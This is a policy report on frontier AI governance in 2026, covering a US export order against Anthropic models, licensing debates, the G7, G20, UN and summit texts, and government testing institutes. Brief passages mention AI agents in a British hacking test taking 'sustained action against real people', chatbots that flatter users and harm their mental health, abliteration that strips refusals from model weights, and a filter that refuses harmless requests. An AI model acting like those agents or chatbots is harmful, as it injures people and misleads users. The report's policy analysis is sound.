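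The dispute took 18 days to resolve. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5.

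Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, send staff to work with the government's testers, supply computing power for government research, and report serious weaknesses quickly. Much of this resembles the voluntary scheme of 2 June, but Anthropic made these commitments while its best models were, or had just been, under an export ban.

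The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce applied that rule to foreigners from every country.

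It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would create the power that Commerce assumed it had.

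Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this reply by analogy with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the export rules do not treat handing over the program as releasing the code. The analogy is good but may not settle the matter, since Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models through distillation. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent, but it has not given up the legal theory and could use it again.

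### What allies and users could do

Foreign governments could do very little in those 18 days because they had no part in the decision and no formal way to challenge it. The AI Office's new powers were still seven weeks away and would not have helped, since the AI Act lets the office order a developer to take a model off the European market but not to keep one there.

Users had somewhat more choice, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, and some critics said the order had backfired by weakening the allies' common defence. According to the German Marshall Fund's analysis, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot stop anyone from using them. A hospital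 in Lyon that lost its American security tool could have switched to a Chinese one, which was not what Commerce intended.

In the longer term, allies can try to depend less on American models. According to the analysis, Europe is likely to move its national-security data gradually to home-grown systems while businesses go on using American technology. Allies also have some leverage, because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea make equipment and components that American developers need. The proposed remedy is a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they escalate. Such a group might have got European agencies an earlier warning, but Washington seems less likely to give the group a say over an order that U.S. officials consider a matter of national security.

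### Is this licensing in practice?

American developers don't formally need permission to release a model, but Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the arrangement as a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had made the same argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, although no single step does. The government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets the model first, and has shown what can happen to a company that releases a model the government considers unsafe.

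OpenAI's next release supports this reading. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad launch. Conner's think tank criticizes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much closer to the political right, also describes the executive order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

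Licensing describes both cases well, because a developer now has strong reason to ask the government before it releases a powerful model. But there are none of the published criteria, written reasons or rights of appeal that normally make licensing tolerable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without any agreed threshold. Two cases in one month are a small sample, though, and the executive order still rules out a licensing requirement. OpenAI also described the limited release as a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process.

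Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. That would clearly be better for developers and for the countries that depend on them. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner leaves open whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a great deal to the British government, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

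### China, South Korea and Britain

China's system is closer to ordinary licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launching a public generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The company tests its model on a large bank of questions and must show that it rarely produces forbidden content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination or false information. If a service breaks the rules, the authorities can order changes or suspend it.

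The Chinese procedure is strict, but it mainly covers the content a model produces for the Chinese public, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks can still pass. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised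 not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Britain relies on its existing regulators. Ofcom can act against illegal content under the Online Safety Act, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and the data-protection authority can act when a company misuses personal data. None of these regulators is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. The AI Security Institute has the expertise but cannot compel developers to do anything. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) describes a bill the government was then drafting to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the AI Security Institute its own legal basis. Britain still has no such law. The paper advised against turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator, arguing that companies would trust it less. That is a fair concern, but if the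 institute does not become a regulator, some other British authority would need the power to act on its findings.

### How far each regime reaches abroad

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (consolidated text, Osborne Clarke, 2026). In practice, the Commission can put pressure on companies with customers, staff or assets in Europe, but it has little leverage over others. It can order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but people who already have a copy can keep using it.

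South Korean law likewise covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, with the same practical limits and much smaller fines. China can block foreign services that break its rules. California's law reaches far because many leading developers are based there and anyone in the world can read the safety frameworks they publish. American export controls reach furthest, since the developer and the people who run the model are usually in the United States. One letter to a company in San Francisco cut off users on every continent within hours, though it would not have had that effect on a Chinese developer.

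Supporters of the AI Act often argue that its rules will spread through the market without any treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A company that can't afford to lose European customers will follow EU rules everywhere if making one global product is cheaper than making a separate one for Europe. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already comply.

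In frontier AI, this is plausible for work that a developer does once per model. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office has no reason to repeat the test for Brazil, and any safeguards it builds into the model will probably go to all customers. Most of the leading American developers have signed the code of practice, which supports this view.

The argument is much weaker for restrictions on what a product may do or when it can go on sale. A developer can change a product only in the places where the law requires it, as in the Grok case, or stay out of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from European users because of regulatory uncertainty. The Brussels effect also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe, so it doesn't apply to a model that a developer never releases. Other countries can therefore expect to benefit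 from some of the testing that EU law requires, but they can't count on an order from Brussels to protect their own users.

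## What have the intergovernmental forums agreed?

Governments without authority over frontier developers can still negotiate with governments that have it. They meet in the OECD, the G7, the G20, a series of AI summits and the United Nations, and since 2019 they have agreed on principles, a code of conduct, a reporting scheme and many declarations. Almost none of this is legally binding. The larger forums have usually agreed on less that is specific to frontier models.

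| Forum | Members | Main output on AI | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 mostly wealthy countries, though others can adhere to its principles | AI Principles, common definitions, incident database | Published comparisons of national policies |
| G7 | Seven wealthy democracies, with the EU | Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary company reports, which the OECD publishes |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | AI principles of 2019 | Depends on each year's presidency |
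| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Declarations, and the International AI Safety Report | Depends on the next host |
| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Yearly reports, and a second Dialogue in May 2027 |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five of them with a veto | Debates | Can bind all states if no permanent member objects |

### The OECD's principles and incident work

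The OECD's members adopted their AI Principles in May 2019. They agreed that AI should benefit people, respect human rights and the rule of law, and be transparent, robust and safe. They also agreed that whoever builds or runs it should be accountable for how it works. In May 2024 they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens to cause undue harm. Brazil, Singapore and several other non-members have also signed up. By the 2024 revision, the principles had 47 adherents, including the EU.

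A government that ignores the OECD's AI principles faces no penalty. OECD staff collect national policies and publish comparisons, which gives officials examples to copy and perhaps embarrasses a few governments that have fallen behind. The OECD's technical work has probably had more influence.

Countries could not pool their records of AI incidents while each defined them differently. In 2024 the OECD published a common definition, which covers events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". In February 2025 it added a reporting framework with 29 criteria, so that authorities can describe similar events in the same way.

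The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases automatically from news reports. This works well for deepfake scandals and car crashes. But the database cannot find a near miss that a frontier developer noticed in its own laboratory and kept to itself, and the OECD has no power to demand a report. Near misses are likely to be the most useful cases for studying the most serious frontier risks.

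### The G7's code of conduct and the reports under it

The G7's members are the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU also takes part. Japan started the Hiroshima Process during its 2023 presidency, and the leaders adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code lists 11 actions, including testing models before and after release, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

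At first nobody checked whether any company followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme, under which it publishes organisations' answers to a standard questionnaire about their risk assessment, security, transparency and governance. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, several Japanese groups such as NTT and Fujitsu, and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

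Because the developers all answer the same questions, an official in a small country can compare how several of them say they handle a given risk. But the companies write the answers themselves and choose how much detail to give, and the OECD does not verify what they submit. A developer can report that it uses outside red teams without saying how long they had or what they found. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*, the EU and its member states have argued that trust should rest on audits, certification and ways of validating what companies report, as well as on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure.

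The scheme may also be losing political support. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the reporting framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers, but that the leaders' texts a month later did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Companies have little reason to spend weeks on a voluntary report if heads of government have lost interest in the scheme.

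### Evian and the "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, a few days after the American order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. France had invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other companies to a working lunch. Euronews (2026) reported that the order worried the allies during the discussion because they had realised that they too could lose access to the best American models at any moment.

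One idea was a scheme to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme could have provided a way around the American restrictions.

The G7 leaders left the idea out of their joint *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which has one paragraph on frontier AI. That paragraph mostly assigns tasks. Finance ministers and central bank governors are to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors and technology companies, and the G7's cyber expert group is to share more information and identify good practice. Elsewhere, the statement calls on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about trade and energy. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported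 the statement.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, gives a more favourable account and quotes a unanimous agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The economic statement does not contain those words. The leaders adopted nine declarations in all, including one on children's safety online. Bitter is more convincing on the guest list, which included AI executives from every G7 country. Bitter takes this as a sign that none of the other members wants to depend on the United States.

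French president Emmanuel Macron said after the summit that he expected progress on access within weeks. Washington lifted its controls on 30 June, but it did so after dealing with Anthropic directly, and it is hard to see what the talks in Evian contributed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

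In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things that AI depends on. At a summit in Washington a week after Evian, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and seven other partners joined, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that Europeans were joining while the White House restricted their access to frontier models, and concludes that allies will be trusted partners "only in some cases". China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

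### The G20 in an American year

The G20 is the smallest regular forum that includes the United States, China and India. At Osaka in June 2019, its leaders endorsed AI principles taken from the OECD's. China, Russia and India thereby endorsed a text they had not negotiated at the OECD, although the principles are so general that none of these governments had to change much.

The G20's work in a given year depends heavily on its presidency, because the host sets the agenda and there is no permanent secretariat. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the other members adopted a declaration anyway. For its own presidency in 2026, it chose to focus on cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting new technology, and it did not invite South Africa. That agenda leaves room for promoting the frontier AI industry but little room for imposing new duties on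 developers. The main warning about frontier AI risks in the G20 this year came from the Financial Stability Board, in its letter to the finance ministers.

The G20's leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and until then the 2019 principles remain the group's main shared text on AI. Britain, which holds the presidency next, wants to bring international AI standards to the 2027 summit, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

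### The AI summits: from safety to adoption

Unlike the G7 and G20, the AI summits have no fixed membership. Each host decides whom to invite and sets the subject, which has changed a great deal since Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

| Summit | Main subject | Who signed the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
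| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, jobs, open and sustainable AI | 58 countries at first, including China, without the United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | 86 countries, including the United States, China and Britain |

At Bletchley, the governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or unintentionally. They also backed a scientific report on the subject, which became the International AI Safety Report. Agreement on frontier risk was strongest at Bletchley, because the United States and China both signed that description of the danger.

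The agreements at the Seoul summit went further but involved fewer countries. Frontier developers made their own safety commitments, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without mitigation. The ministers hoped to make progress on these thresholds before the next summit, in Paris.

The Paris summit produced no such threshold. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it largely to attract investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. Discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence and security institute. The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room, and some companies and researchers held their safety sessions in hotels around the city.

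The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports 58 signatories to a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. A stronger text on security might therefore have persuaded Britain to sign, but probably not the United States.

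India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in a developing country. Its hosts cared most about who benefits from AI, a reasonable priority for a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and welcomed several voluntary projects, including ones to share useful applications and widen access to computing power. The United States and Britain both signed this time, and the text gave governments very little to object to because it placed no concrete obligations on frontier developers.

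Leading frontier developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their models, and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. The usage data could help governments plan for changes in the job market. Better multilingual testing has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But neither promise affects whether a developer may release a dangerous model, which was the main subject at Bletchley 27 months earlier.

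Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It will have to choose between a broad membership, as at the New Delhi summit, and a narrower subject, as at Bletchley, unless the incidents of 2026 have changed some governments' minds.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron returned to the subject of AI safety on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, when he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both companies and governments signed. This is unusual for a diplomatic text, and it means developers cannot say they had no part in the wording.

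The Canadian and Dutch governments list different signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omits Sakana AI. The Canadian page states that the declaration is open to new endorsements, which may explain the added countries.

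The wording also differs slightly. On the Canadian page, the participants want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch page and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". One of the texts may be an earlier draft, but the difference matters because verification is what many governments find hardest to accept. The Call does not explain how anyone would carry it out.

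The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so neither of the main home governments has signed, but OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the text without their government.

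The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers said they would disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". This is the most interesting commitment because the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out models that a developer has not yet put on the market.

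Many of the other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that currently gives outside testers a week can continue to do so. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and loss-of-control events, but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also acknowledge the problem of abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but do not say what developers of open-weight models should do about it.

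The Call contains no deadlines and no shared limits on acceptable risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. That criticism is fair, since nobody could show in a year that a signatory had missed a target. It would at least be easy to check whether the public repository exists.

### Two scientific reports with the same chair

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it in the Dialogue. Both are limited to non-military AI.

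The panel's forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed a list, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

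The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first assessment on 1 July. Tanner and colleagues summarise its findings. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also documented links between severe mental-health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily. Overall, the panel argues that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

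The panel made no policy recommendations because the co-chairs feared that doing so would politicise its work. At the launch, however, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's caution is understandable, since a panel that told the United States or China what to do would soon have to defend its mandate. But it leaves diplomats to work out for themselves what a four-month doubling time means for, say, the timing of safety tests.

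The panel is separate from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The British government provides the report's secretariat, and governments and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). The report has a much narrower scope, covering only the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks.

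The UN panel covers seven areas, from economic effects and human rights to culture and child safety. It has a smaller team than the International AI Safety Report and a much larger subject, so the report is probably the better place to start on how well safeguards against biological misuse work. The UN panel has the better claim to speak to all governments, because the General Assembly appointed it and its members come from all five UN regions. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva, called it critical that the panel can work free of external pressure. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press in July argued that the panel's first report had not yet established its independence.

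Experts at a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the two reports converging on many of the same issues, including biosecurity, labour markets, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Both also identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Having two reports is less wasteful if they reach similar conclusions by different routes, but they are not fully independent because Bengio leads both.

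### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, as could companies, researchers and campaign groups. For many smaller states, it was the first meeting on AI governance that they could join. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants.

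Not all participants wanted to discuss frontier risks. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received beforehand, governments put capacity-building (computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government whose hospitals lack reliable electricity has good reasons to prioritise capacity-building. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU warned of a race to the bottom.

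The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussion in their own name, and governments did not negotiate a declaration. The co-chairs found convergence on several points. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the promise of AI for development, provided that countries build capacity as well as gain access, and the persistent divides in computing power, data and skills. Issuing a summary avoids weeks of negotiation over wording, but no government has agreed to anything in it.

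Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Finlay (2026), who co-led the Dialogue's work on safety, complained in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks with "no structured way to talk to one another". They asked for a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before the next session. They also want a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to attend, and they want the UN to compile a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. The baseline seems the most useful of these proposals, since it would show governments how much they have already agreed to across separate texts.

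The Dialogue's next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha as co-chairs. This will be the last session under the current mandate, although the panel's term runs for three years. Guterres, who has promoted both the Dialogue and the panel, leaves office at the end of 2026. If the General Assembly does not renew the Dialogue, the panel will keep writing reports after the meetings they are meant for have ended.

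### The Security Council

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The Paris Call lists this meeting among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, but mentions no resolution or decision from it. The Council had held earlier debates on AI, the first in July 2023 under a British presidency.

The UN Security Council is the only one of these forums that can impose duties on every state. It did this in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all countries to pass laws to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. It could in principle require similar laws for the most dangerous AI models. But a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council has held several debates on AI, probably because a debate doesn't require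 that agreement.

### What became of two agreed phrases

Critics often complain that forums produce only texts. One way to test this is to check whether particular phrases from those texts later appear in a law or are reflected in what companies do.

The first phrase comes from the OECD's definition of an AI system. In November 2023 the members agreed on a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU was then finishing the AI Act. The European Commission had originally proposed defining AI by a list of programming techniques, which would have become outdated quickly. Negotiators replaced the list with wording close to the OECD's, and the same phrase is now in Article 3 of the Act. The Council of Europe's AI convention uses a very similar definition, and California's frontier AI law also refers to a system that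 can infer from its input how to generate outputs.

The OECD's definition of AI entered binding law on two continents within two years. A developer's lawyers can now apply much the same test under EU and California law to decide whether a product is AI. However, the definition was easy to agree on because it imposes no duties. The heaviest obligations on frontier developers depend on other criteria, such as the number of computing operations used to train a model, and legislators chose those themselves.

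The second phrase is more demanding. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 asked developers to report publicly on their systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Leading companies now publish long documents of this kind, usually called system cards or model cards, with most major releases. But the G7 was writing down a practice that the better companies already had. Google researchers had proposed model cards in 2018, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before the G7 adopted the code.

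The code did not make companies reliably publish model documentation on release either. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it called the model experimental and published a model card only about three weeks later. Google had supported the Hiroshima Process from early on and filed its own report under the scheme that spring. No government could use the code to act on the delay.

Some jurisdictions have since written similar duties into law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to explain a model's "capabilities and limitations" to businesses that build on it. California's release reports must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. It is hard to show that either legislature took the idea from the G7, because it was already common among AI researchers. The Hiroshima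 code may have helped by making the duty look uncontroversial.

In the Paris Call, three years after the code, developers again promised to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". California law already required much of this from OpenAI and Anthropic. For a smaller signatory such as Synthesia, which makes AI video tools and is well below California's thresholds, the promise was closer to a new, though voluntary, commitment.

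## What do the government testing institutes do together?

Governments have signed many texts that call for testing frontier models, and a small group of public institutes now does some of that testing. Ten of them belong to an international network, which has published three joint exercises. The exercises were modest, but they are the best public evidence of how far one government can rely on another's results.

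### How an institute tests a model

An institute needs the developer's cooperation to evaluate a model, unless the model is open-weight. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that developers often give CAISI, the American institute, versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses to plan an attack on a computer network may still be able to plan one, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

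Next, the institute decides what to measure and chooses the tasks. The network's guidance for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), recommends defining the ability precisely and then checking that the tasks measure it. A chemistry exam, for example, may not show whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work. Evaluators also avoid "saturated" tests, on which all the best models score about equally well, and tests whose questions a model may have seen in training.

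Staff then write prompts, give the model any tools it needs, such as a command line, and limit how long it may work. To find out the most a model can do, they try different prompts and settings until its performance stops improving, which evaluators call elicitation. A second AI model often grades the answers. Staff compare a sample of its grades with human judgements and read transcripts to find out why the tested model failed.

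Finally, the institute reports its findings to its own government and to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to fix any weakness before release. It may not publish everything it found. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal to be open about methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks.

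The tests themselves can be dangerous. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken "sustained action against real people". The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its work around 1 October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

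### What gives an institute access

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science and technology ministry. CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. Both depend mainly on voluntary agreements with AI companies. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Developers can also refuse to give the institutes access to their models. Kelly (2026) reported on 25 September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the British institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The EU AI Office can compel access under the AI Act, but it is also a regulator.

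### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after ten countries and the EU promised in Seoul to cooperate on AI safety science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the institutes as "technical organisations".

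In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, and it describes fairly well what the members had been doing together.

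In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The points include stating a test's aim in advance, reporting uncertainty, and describing methods so that others can repeat the work. The members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be or how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

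The July 2026 guidance is more detailed but covers only existing tests that are graded automatically. It leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a harmful task, which are among the most important tests for frontier risks. The members plan to work on agents next.

China is not a member of the network and did not join the Seoul declaration that led to it. In February 2025, Chinese research bodies set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It mostly connects existing universities and laboratories.

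The network's members test Chinese models anyway. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint American and British study, included a test of how well the Chinese model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The British institute has also found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. These studies do not cover models that Chinese developers have not yet released.

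### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed models, open and closed |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Agents facing fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |
| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Britain | Singapore, Britain, Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |

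The 2024 pilot is the most useful for comparing institutes, because three of them tested the same model on the same questions. They chose easy, well-known tests because they wanted to compare methods. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

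The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap in maths scores to limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final number from the text. After the teams shared their code and logs, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the scores differed because the institutes had prompted the model differently:

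| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| Britain | Basic, without examples | 73.3 |

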